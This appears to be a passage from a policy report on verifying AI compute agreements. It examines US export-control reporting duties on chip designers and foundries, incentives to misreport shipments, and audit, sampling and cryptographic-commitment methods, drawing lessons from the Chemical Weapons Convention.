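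Huawei's output is small by world standards but large compared with the amounts the draft treaty is meant to control. At the estimated rate for late 2025, the chips it makes in three months could exceed the treaty's upper training limit in a little over two hours. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure might manage a few states that refused tracking, but that enough untracked hardware in such states could make the whole effort infeasible. China would be the hardest case, because it has its own designers and foundries and so depends less on anyone who does report.

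Including China would add only about three percentage points to an agreement's world coverage, but the agreement could then cover nearly all known deliveries to the Chinese market if its reporting threshold were low enough to catch the smaller Chinese designers. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, only Huawei would certainly have reported for 2025, and the output of Alibaba and Baidu would have remained unknown unless they were above the threshold. With a threshold of 20,000, Cambricon would have reported too, and Alibaba and Baidu would at least have had to show that they were below it.

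## Reports that governments already require from chip designers

The United States already requires companies in the chip supply chain to report some of the facts that a compute agreement would need. These duties come from U.S. export controls, which also apply to foreign-made chips if American technology went into making them, and so cover TSMC in Taiwan. Few of the duties apply specifically to chip designers. Nvidia has to report when it exports a chip or applies for a license, but foundries, freight forwarders and data centers have had to file reports too.

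The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026. The reports go to BIS. The Census Bureau and the customs service can also read export filings.

| Duty | Who reports | What | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | Details of the shipment | Before each export | In force |
| License application | Company that wants to export | Quantity and end user | Each application | In force for some destinations |
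| Approved data centers abroad | Data center operator | Inventory log and a report | Every six months | Abolished November 19, 2026 |
| Shipments to US-owned companies in five countries | Exporter | Product, speed, quantity, date, parties, destination | Monthly | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Foundry rule | Foundry | Designer, product, quantity | Quarterly | In force, with the largest designers exempt |
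| H200-class sales to China | License applicant | Units shipped for use in the United States | Each application | In force, but Nvidia has stopped these sales |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers | Location of exported chips, suspected diversion | For the Commerce Department to settle | Not yet law |

### Export filings and licenses

Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder enters the details in a government database, the Automated Export System, which returns a number as proof of filing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the government keeps the filings from the public for commercial and security reasons. Another party to an agreement could check a US total against the filings only if Washington shared them.

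The database covers only goods that leave the United States. Most accelerators are made in Taiwan, and a server assembled there can go straight to a data center in Japan. US export law still applies to that server, but because it never leaves an American port, nobody files a record of the shipment. How many shipments are missing from the database depends on where companies assemble their servers.

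Companies also need a license to send advanced accelerators to some countries, and the application states the quantity and the end user. BIS can add up the licenses and filings for one data center, but this gives only the total ever shipped there. If 50,000 chips went to a site over three years, and the owner then scrapped 4,000 and sold 6,000, the records would still show 50,000. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but the paper suggests that BIS could extend the rules to require them.

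### Data centers abroad

BIS once required inventory logs from data centers approved under its Data Center Validated End User program, through which it could clear a site in advance to receive controlled chips. Operators also had to report to BIS every six months. Nothing else in US export law came as close to the registers that states would update at least every 90 days under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues.

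BIS abolished the program on November 19, 2026, in a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also introduced a new source of information about end users. A company now needs a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives companies from China, or certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. The requirement can also arise later, if a data center that already has the chips begins renting them to such a customer.

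BIS expects exporters to collect records of how a data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses to provide them, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These records cover the data center's customers, about whom chip designers usually know least. But the exporter keeps the records, and no rule requires it to send them to BIS every month or quarter.

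The monthly reports in the table come from another part of the November rule, which requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts recipients whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so the first deadline would have been December 1.

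The monthly report that BIS requires on chip exports is close to the shipment report that an agreement would need, although it leaves out serial numbers and inventory. It also covers chips that a company keeps for its own use. For example, Google would have to report sending its TPUs to its own data center in Malaysia, because that is an export. BIS does not normally require a license or a monthly report for shipments to close allies, such as TPUs that Google sends to its own data center in Japan.

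### The foundry rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, after observing persistent attempts to get around its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. According to the rule, a customer could misstate how fast its chip was, and the foundry could not easily tell from the design file, which contracts might even forbid it to analyze.

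The rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry that makes an advanced logic chip has to presume that it is a data center accelerator and needs a license, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved.
- An approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a controlled accelerator.
- The designer counts as "authorized". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another restricted country, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

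The original approved list has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet. It also includes the custom-chip suppliers Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, so a TPU has an approved designer whichever company the foundry regards as its customer.

Foundries have to report only on authorized designers. Every quarter, they send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each designer's name and contact details, a completed vetting form, and the name and quantity of each controlled chip they sold to that designer, under the bureau's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"* (2025). Reports are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. BIS put this duty on foundries because very few of them can make such chips, so a handful of reports can cover many designers.

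The exemption for approved designers leaves nearly all AI computing power out of the reports foundries send to BIS. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for about 97 percent of tracked computing power at the end of 2025, and foundries need not report any chips they make for them. A foundry would still have to report exact quantities for a small designer in Taiwan that orders a few thousand accelerators. The exemption makes sense for a rule meant to catch front companies, but it means a world count based on these reports would miss the largest designers.

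Designers also appear in the reports only briefly. Authorized status was due to become temporary on April 13, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer must have applied for approval to count as authorized, and the status lasts only 180 days. If the Bureau approves the designer in that time, the reports on it end; otherwise, it loses its authorized status. A new designer might therefore appear in about two quarterly reports.

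The foundry rule is in force. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the same month, would have required licenses worldwide, but the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) describes it as never enforced. That document rescinds the diffusion rule and tightens the foundry rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a foundry now needs a license to ship an advanced accelerator to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. The firm expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot qualify as authorized. The extension and the tightening show that BIS considers the foundry rule active, but not how closely it checks the foundries' reports.

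As a result, BIS should know who designs almost every accelerator that a law-abiding foundry outside China makes, because it has approved the designer, received reports about it or issued a license. This would help a monitoring body find designers that had failed to register. But OpenAI's chip might go unreported if the foundry treats OpenAI's supplier Broadcom as the designer, because Broadcom was on the original list and OpenAI was not.

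BIS could turn the rule into something close to a production count by ending the exemption for approved designers. TSMC would then report quarterly quantities for Nvidia and the in-house programs, and Taiwan would not need to join a treaty. When BIS issued the rule, it said that it might impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raised security concerns. BIS would first have to define the unit being counted, because the rule requires the number of "integrated circuits" and a Blackwell package contains two processor dies.

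### A share of the revenue from China

*Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the two companies agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China. The deal reversed an earlier ban, and the Commerce Department began to license Nvidia's H20. AMD's equivalent chip was the MI308. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets.

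The two companies' combined Chinese sales were projected at more than $25 billion, so the government's share would have been at least $3.75 billion. To check the payments, officials would need each company's revenue from China but not the number of chips sold, which the reported terms did not limit. Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security objected that the government should not allow the sales at all if the H20 was a security risk, and had no reason to charge for them if it was not.

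In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that the more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X could also go to China, for a fee of 25 percent, according to JD Supra. The government appears to collect the fee as an import duty. A proclamation of January 14, 2026 put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The export rule that took effect the next day requires an American laboratory to test the chips before they go to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through US customs, which creates an import record as well as an export record.

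### How a sales count becomes a legal limit

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to chips below 21,000 units of total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of roughly 15,800 units, about the same as an H100. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips. It now considers each application individually if the applicant makes the certifications listed in the rule.

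The applicant has to tell BIS how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also supply evidence that exports to China and Macau will be no more than half of that, counted from the day the chip first shipped to American customers. For a single model, the limit works as follows:

further units allowed for China = 0.5 × units shipped for use in the United States − units already exported to China and Macau

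Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s for use in the United States and 200,000 to China. It could send China another 300,000. If American customers turned out to have installed 200,000 of the million abroad, the US figure would drop to 800,000 and the remaining allowance to 200,000. Nvidia would lose 100,000 potential sales because of where customers keep their chips, a detail that rarely matters to a company's accounts.

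Nvidia may invoice a server builder in California that ships half its machines to Europe, so the invoice total is not the number the rule requires. Nvidia has to find out from its customers where the chips are used, or estimate. BIS has said that it will routinely confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it has not said what evidence of use in the United States would be enough.

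The rule's introduction limits the quantity of the product shipped, while its legal text limits total processing performance. The two limits are equivalent for a single model, since each unit has the same rating, but could differ if an application covered several models. The text also doesn't specify whose exports to China count toward the total. In the example, if two server builders each applied to export 200,000 H200s, each application would fit within the remaining allowance of 300,000, but together they would exceed it, so BIS would have to add up the applications itself. A server builder would also need Nvidia's help to state the US total, because only the designer can count everyone's H200s.

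The limit was probably strict enough to matter. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, and to fill those orders legally, Nvidia would have had to ship over four million for use in the United States. Huang's count of all Hopper chips, including H100s, was four million for the whole world outside China. Outsiders cannot work out the actual ceiling because Nvidia has not published a separate total for the H200.

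Even a strict ceiling of this kind limits sales to only one country. If American customers bought another 400,000 H200s in the example, the ceiling for China would rise by 200,000, and the two countries together could receive 600,000 more. The formula leaves out sales to Europe and the Gulf, and all Blackwell and Rubin chips. An agreement to limit computing power would need a fixed number in place of the US sales figure. A fixed number for one designer would still not cap total output, because rivals could use the factory capacity it gave up.

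The rule requires the applicant to certify that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Institute for Progress pointed out that Nvidia cannot see TSMC's other orders, so it is certifying something that only TSMC could confirm.

The rule was still in effect in December 2026 but was producing few figures. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under license and had told investors to expect no revenue from there. It had still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

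### The Chip Security Act

The rules so far apply to chips leaving the factory or the country. The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors after export and to notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This would be the most direct reporting duty on designers in US law.

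The bill has sponsors in both parties, including Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga in the House. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and by November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

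Under the draft, a chip's location could be established by facility inspections, statements by the company or a system in which the chip answers a message from a server. The last is the hardest to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found it the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). A customer's signed statement adds little to what a designer can already collect, while regular replies from chips would give a monitoring body a current list of working machines by country.

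Supporters argue that smugglers keep diverting chips after legal sales and that the means of tracking them already exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

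Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence that such monitoring is workable. On November 30 it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software it had offered as an option a year earlier. Eastland reports that the software can show the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia is unlikely to require software it thinks unworkable, so the industry's objection now rests more on cost and on how many customers the duty would cover. The requirement covers only some foreign buyers and no server builders.

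In October 2026 Nvidia also said that authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of chip diversion, "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already had, Infobae reports. Epoch AI's estimates, which put diverted chips at roughly a third of China's computing power, do not support this.

The bill would let the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring advanced processors to have a license to operate. That proposal raises the objections to remote control that Ansari describes.

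Congress is likely to pass two related measures in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rentals of computing power. Unlike these bills, the Chip Security Act would create a regular flow of information about where chips are.

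### Chips outside every rule

All of these duties apply only when a chip is exported or a foundry has doubts about a customer, and neither is true of most accelerators. According to Epoch AI's customs-based data, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. If the same share applied to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, more than 14 million were in the United States, whose rules did not require a regular count of them.

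If Nvidia sells a Rubin system to Microsoft for a data center in Virginia, TSMC need not report the chips, because both companies are approved designers. The sale needs no export license, and if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not cover a system that stays in the country. A TPU that Google installs in Iowa is even less visible to the government, because Google doesn't sell it to a customer. Customs officers may have recorded the arrival of the parts, but no rule requires anyone to match their records with a designer's total.

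Chinese designers' chips are missing from these reports for a different reason. A designer whose parent company is headquartered in China cannot be an approved or authorized designer under the US rule, so no foundry that follows the rule would report its chips. Huawei relies on SMIC, which sends BIS no such reports. In 2025, Chinese designers' chips were a small share of the world total but most of those that reached the Chinese market through known channels.

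BIS's records of the remaining exports vary by country. It should have good records for Malaysia, where each legal shipment now needs either a license or a monthly report. It has much less data on Japan or Germany, which have few restrictions and may receive servers directly from Asian factories. Judging by these reports alone, a state could hide chips more easily in a trusted country than in a suspected one.

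The gap in American reporting on domestic chips would be hard to close with export law. The statute behind BIS's rules authorizes it to regulate exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. A duty on Nvidia and Google to report what they install or sell at home would probably need a separate legal basis. The H200 rule avoided this problem by requiring a domestic count as a condition of an export license, but it applies only to companies that want to sell that class of chip to China. Google has never had to give BIS such a count for TPUs that it keeps in its own American data centers.

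## Whether designers' reports could be trusted and checked

Even if Congress required Nvidia and Google to report every accelerator they ship or install, a monitoring body would still have to decide whether the reports were true. Washington would also have to convince Beijing that they were, and Beijing would have to convince Washington that Huawei's reports were true.

### Reasons to misreport

The most obvious motive for misreporting is to avoid losing sales, and the rule determines whether a company would gain by reporting too few chips or too many. Under a cap on shipments, a designer could sell one more package for every package it left out of its report. Ten thousand omitted Blackwells would be worth $380 million to $490 million at Epoch AI's estimated prices for the later version. The US rule on H200 exports gives companies a reason to overcount American sales instead. It sets China's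 allowance at half of what American customers receive, so an applicant that wrongly counted 100,000 chips as American could export 50,000 more.

Designers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Microsoft would not want Google to know how many Rubin systems it has bought, and Nvidia would not want AMD to see its customer list. A monitoring body could publish only totals, but a total can still reveal a single company's shipments. By the estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents and AMD shipped 226,000. If the body published the sum for merchant designers, AMD could subtract its own number and learn Nvidia's exactly.

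Shipment counts would move share prices as well. Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped weeks before it publishes its quarterly results, and anyone who saw the count early could trade on it. US securities rules forbid a listed company to give such figures to investors or market professionals before everyone else, but they don't stop the company from giving them to a government or to someone who has agreed to keep them confidential. Securities law would therefore be a weak reason to withhold a report. Leaks are a more serious worry, since some of an international body's staff might be beyond the reach of American prosecutors. The simplest remedy is to make each report due after the company publishes its results. The monthly export reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 are due sooner than that, so exporters already give one government some unpublished figures.

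Pressure from a designer's own government would be the hardest motive to counter. A government that wanted a secret cluster could order 50,000 accelerators under a classified contract and tell the designer to leave them off its list. The designer would then face no legal penalty at home for the omission.

### Reasons to report accurately

Every year, outside auditors examine a listed company's revenue and inventory in dollars. Nvidia and AMD publish the value of their inventories but not the number of chips, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. If Nvidia sold 3 million Blackwells for $100 billion but declared only 2.54 million, its audited revenue would still be correct. The implied average price would be about $39,400 instead of $33,300, and outsiders would find either price believable.

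Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to mislead investors. Ten thousand Blackwell chips missing from a warehouse would be worth around $400 million, about a third of one percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Under an agreement, the same auditors could also certify unit counts, which would be a modest extension of their work because the invoices they sample already list quantities.

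Nvidia once reported a correct sales total but an incorrect account of its customers. In 2022 it paid the US Securities and Exchange Commission $5.5 million to settle charges that it had failed to tell investors how much of its growth in gaming chip sales came from cryptocurrency miners. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. The penalty equals about six minutes of Nvidia's revenue at its late-2026 rate.

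Individuals who misreport risk more than their companies do. Knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency is a crime that can bring five years in prison, and executives who certify false financial accounts risk longer sentences. But those laws protect American agencies and investors, so a false figure sent directly to an international body might not break any law unless the parties to the agreement passed one.

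Then there are the employees. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, consider whistleblower programs simple, well precedented and ready to use. They call the effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A small calculation illustrates this:

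chance that someone talks = 1 − (1 − chance that each person talks)^(number of people)

If 50 people know about hidden shipments and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting them in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 64 percent. If only five people know, the chance is 10 percent. Both figures hold only if people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do.

Hiding a large volume of Nvidia chips would probably involve people in sales, finance and logistics, plus others at the packaging plant and the server builder. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work, and they include chip production among the claims that these methods could test. I think this is right for a company that cheats on its own initiative. But a government that ran the scheme could choose the people involved and punish anyone who talked, which would push the 2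 percent towards zero.

### What public data would miss

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell packages was 460,000 below Nvidia's own figure of 3 million. The gap doesn't suggest that Nvidia was hiding anything, since the higher number came from Nvidia. But if Nvidia had falsely declared 2.54 million, its number would have matched the best public estimate, and comparing the two would not have revealed the missing 460,000 packages.

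The missing chips would add up as follows, using the rated speed and power of the GB200:

hidden computing power = 460,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.16 million H100-equivalents

hidden power demand = 460,000 × 2,090 watts ≈ 0.96 gigawatts

That is about as much power as one of the largest AI data centers draws in 2026. In computing power, the gap is about 2.4 times what Epoch AI estimated for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025, and two-thirds of what it thought OpenAI could use then. On the assumptions in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the hidden chips would exceed the upper limit on training in about 15 minutes.

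Epoch AI publishes the code and price assumptions for its Nvidia model, so a designer could calculate which false number would look right. The company could run the model on its own forthcoming revenue and declare the result.

The amount that could go unseen grows with the industry. If the world's designers shipped about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia kept its 65 percent share, a 15 percent error in Nvidia's shipments would be nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents that quarter. For Google, Epoch AI's revision raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent, and an error of that size on the 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped would be 720,000. These errors wouldn't all fall in the same direction every quarter, so they shouldn't be added up over a year.

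Satellites and electricity data would probably reveal a gigawatt site regardless of what was declared. They would work less well if the owner split the 460,000 chips among 460 buildings with 1,000 chips each. Each building would need about two megawatts for its computing equipment, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether inspectors could find sites of that size.

### Following the paper

An auditor who can see a designer's records does not need to guess at prices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a procedure for exports that would also work for domestic sales with small changes. The auditor first checks that the parties and quantities agree across the purchase order, the commercial invoice and the buyer's statement of use. The auditor then matches these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log.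 If the order and invoice both show 5,000 packages and the receiving log shows 4,200, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 800.

These documents come from several companies, so a forger would need accomplices or very good forgeries, though a determined cheat could still manage it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that language models could do much of the reading, which would help a body with few staff. It also suggests letting accredited private auditors do the work, but nobody has set up a system to accredit them.

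For chips that Google or Meta designs, an auditor could check the custom-chip supplier's accounts as well as the list of identifiers it provides as confirmation. Google's recorded payments to Broadcom, for example, should match Broadcom's recorded receipts from Google, after allowing for timing. Hiding a purchase would then require false entries at two listed companies with different auditors. Broadcom has a reason to protect Google, however, because Google is one of its largest customers and could move orders to MediaTek or Marvell if Broadcom embarrassed it.

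Customs data come from officials, although the companies fill in the forms. A customs authority records value, weight, origin and destination under a numerical product code, and the codes mix accelerators with many other goods. Chemicals posed the same problem. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) reports that 33 of the most traded chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's control lists received their own international customs codes in January 2017. Governments could ask for a code for data center accelerators. It would help with chips that cross a border, such as Blackwells going from Taiwan to Texas, but not with Huawei chips made and installed in China.

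Foundry records are the best check on designers' reports if the foundry opens them to inspectors. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI could only estimate TSMC's 2025 packaging capacity at between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers, allowing for the delay before chips ship. At 16 Blackwells a wafer, the 45,000-wafer difference could hold 720,000 packages, more than the discrepancy the estimate would be meant to resolve. TSMC's own logs would give a single figure, which inspectors would adjust for failed packages and unshipped stock.

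### Sampling chips

Documents can all agree and still be false, so someone eventually has to inspect the chips. An inspector can pick chips from the records and check that they exist where the records place them, which catches false entries. An inspector can also pick chips found at a site and check that they appear in the records, which catches omissions.

The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the designer's list and asks to see those chips. This reveals chips that are not at their listed locations, but not chips that the designer left off the list, since the inspector never picks them.

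To find omissions, the inspector has to start from chips in the world, note their serial numbers and look for them in the list. The chance of success depends on the share of chips that the designer omitted:

chance of finding at least one omission = 1 − (1 − share omitted)^(chips sampled)

If the designer had omitted 460,000 of 3 million chips from its report, a random sample of 20 chips would expose the omission 96 percent of the time. Detecting an omission of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take a sample of about 300 chips, and detecting one of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Those samples are small for an inspectorate. But detecting the omission of seven Blackwells, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, with the same confidence would mean checking about a million of the 3 million.

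The formula also assumes a random sample of all chips, but a cheater would keep the omitted chips away from inspectors, so a sample drawn in declared data centers would find none of them. Inspectors would have to sample at a point every chip passes through, in practice the packaging plant, before anyone knows which chips will be omitted.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear agreements, under which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declared accounts with measurements and surveillance. Early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite them. Later, stronger rules let inspectors look into suspicious sites much more often, and rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major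 failure of the strongest systems, though an undetected failure would not appear in the review.

Serial numbers also need checking. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and look for tampered labels. A signed reply from the chip would be better evidence of its identity than a serial-number sticker.

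Even that depends on the designer being honest, because the designer assigns the identifiers and could give a hidden chip the same number as a declared one. Inspectors would notice only if they found that number in two places.

### Committing to records without showing them

Sampling also helps with confidentiality, because an inspector who checks 300 of 3 million chips doesn't need to see the records for the rest. But if the designer keeps the full list to itself, it can rewrite the entries chosen for checking before handing them over. To prevent this, the designer can first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the whole list without revealing it. After that, it can't change any entry without the inspector noticing.

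The tool is a hash function, which turns any record into a fixed-length fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, but even a slight change to the record gives an entirely different one, and nobody can work out the record from its fingerprint. The example below uses two-digit fingerprints to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Shipment | Record, which the company keeps secret | Fingerprint |
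|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 packages to a cloud company | 38 |
| B | 3,000 packages to a server builder | 71 |
| C | 8,000 packages to another server builder | 05 |
| D | 2,000 packages to a research laboratory | 64 |

The company combines the fingerprints in pairs. The toy rule is:

combined fingerprint = last two digits of (3 × left + 7 × right)

A and B give 3 × 38 + 7 × 71 = 611, so their combined fingerprint is 11. C and D give 3 × 5 + 7 × 64 = 463, so theirs is 63. Combining 11 and 63 gives 3 × 11 + 7 × 63 = 474, or 74. The company publishes only the 74.

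A month later the inspector picks shipment C at random. The company hands over the record for C, D's fingerprint (64) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (11). The inspector computes C's fingerprint from the record (05), repeats the two sums above and gets 74, so the record is the one the company committed to. The inspector can then compare it with the server builder's receiving log, without learning anything about who bought the chips in A, B and D.

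Suppose the company had tried to change C to 6,000 packages after the inspector picked it. The altered record would have a different fingerprint, say 26. The sums would then give 526, or 26, for C and D, and 215, or 15, at the top, which doesn't match the published 74.

With only 100 possible fingerprints, a cheat could soon find a false record that matched. The standard hash function SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible outputs, which makes such a search hopeless. Each doubling of the list adds only one step, so for a list of 3 million packages, the company would hand over one record and 22 fingerprints. Web browsers already check websites' security certificates against public logs built in this way.

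The company must add a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, and reveal that number only when an inspector samples the record. Otherwise, a rival who suspected that shipment A was 5,000 packages to a certain cloud company could compute the fingerprint of that guess and see whether it matched.

A company can commit to a false list, but the commitment makes omissions harder to explain away. If the list is in order of serial number, an inspector who finds chip 5,120 in a data center can ask for its entry. The company must either produce the entry or show two neighboring ones, such as 5,119 and 5,124, with nothing between them, which proves that it left the chip out. It can't add the entry afterwards. Publishing the code also lets Washington and Beijing confirm that they are checking the same list.

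Baker and colleagues would prefer states to make their declarations through confidentiality-preserving technologies of this general kind. The mathematics is easier than getting the companies to agree on what a record contains, and the precedents suggest that reporting goes wrong over that agreement.

### Chemical transfers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare each year how much of certain chemicals they imported and exported, and to name the other country. These chemicals have civilian uses. For example, phosgene, a First World War weapon on the convention's third list, is used to make plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a transfer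 counts as a discrepancy if only one side declares it or if the two amounts differ by more than a set threshold.

The figures for 2023 come from OPCW (2025) and those for 2019 from the Stimson Center.

| Year | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

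The two sides of the trade disagree about 70% of the time, and four years of effort to fix this barely changed the rate.

Little of this is likely to be cheating. In its review of the 2015 discrepancies, the OPCW found that the most common causes were differences in how states applied the agreed rules and collected their data. Some states get their data from producers, and others from importers, customs officers or end users. The reply form that the OPCW sends to states lists similar causes, according to its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022). Some countries use their own weight thresholds instead of the convention's, which range from 1 kilogram for the most sensitive chemicals to 30 tonnes for those on the third list.

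Mixtures also cause mismatched declarations. Under the agreed rule, a mixture must be declared if more than 30 percent of it is a chemical on the third list. If a company ships 100 tonnes of a 40 percent mixture to a country whose own limit is 50 percent, the exporting state declares the transfer and the importing state does not, though each has followed its own law. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a mismatch in both years.

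If honest transfers often produce mismatches, a mismatch is only weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one transfer in 100 were illicit and every illicit one showed a mismatch. If 70 percent of honest transfers also showed one, a mismatch would imply only a 1.4 percent chance of cheating. If only 2 percent of honest transfers did, the chance would be 34 percent, and inspectors would have good reason to follow up every mismatch.

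Reports of chip shipments should match better than reports of chemical shipments, because chips don't vary in concentration, each has a serial number, and a handful of companies would file most of the reports. But several causes of the chemical discrepancies would also affect chips, including shipments in transit on a reporting date, thresholds that differ between countries, and disagreement about which unit to count. If Nvidia reported packages and a customs office counted dies, their figures would differ for every shipment of two-die Blackwell packages.

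The OPCW also inspects chemical plants. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", its term for serious doubts. After 108 of them, it recommended adding information to declarations, and it found that it should not have visited three sites, because the declarations were wrong. Only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities did so on time. Most of the errors look clerical, but they were still occurring after the system had been running for more than 25 years.

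Syria declared its chemical weapons program in 2013 and then amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and activities with six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open, and the inspectors did not consider the declaration accurate and complete. They could establish that Syria's account was false, but its refusal to cooperate kept them from establishing the true one for over a decade.

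Under the convention, reporting trade data does not automatically expose a company to inspection, according to UK government guidance for British companies. A similar rule for chips would leave Nvidia's figures unchecked at their source, because Nvidia has no factory for inspectors to visit. From the start, the agreement would have to include the right to audit a designer's offices and sales records.

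### The Commerce Department's request in 2021

The closest precedent for asking chip companies for data came during the 2021 chip shortage. On September 24, the US Commerce Department published the *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) in the Federal Register, which asked companies to voluntarily provide information about inventories, demand and deliveries. According to the American Economic Association, the request covered both foreign and American companies, including chip designers, foundries, packaging plants, distributors and end users.

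More than 150 companies, including nearly all the major chip producers, replied to the voluntary request despite its short deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. This good response suggests that large companies will give a government a lot of information when senior officials ask for it and the industry has something to gain.

The department would not publish business secrets, but a company that included them had to supply a second version that the public could read, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That arrangement protects a company from its rivals, but it does not protect the company's customers, many of whom were not American, from the government.

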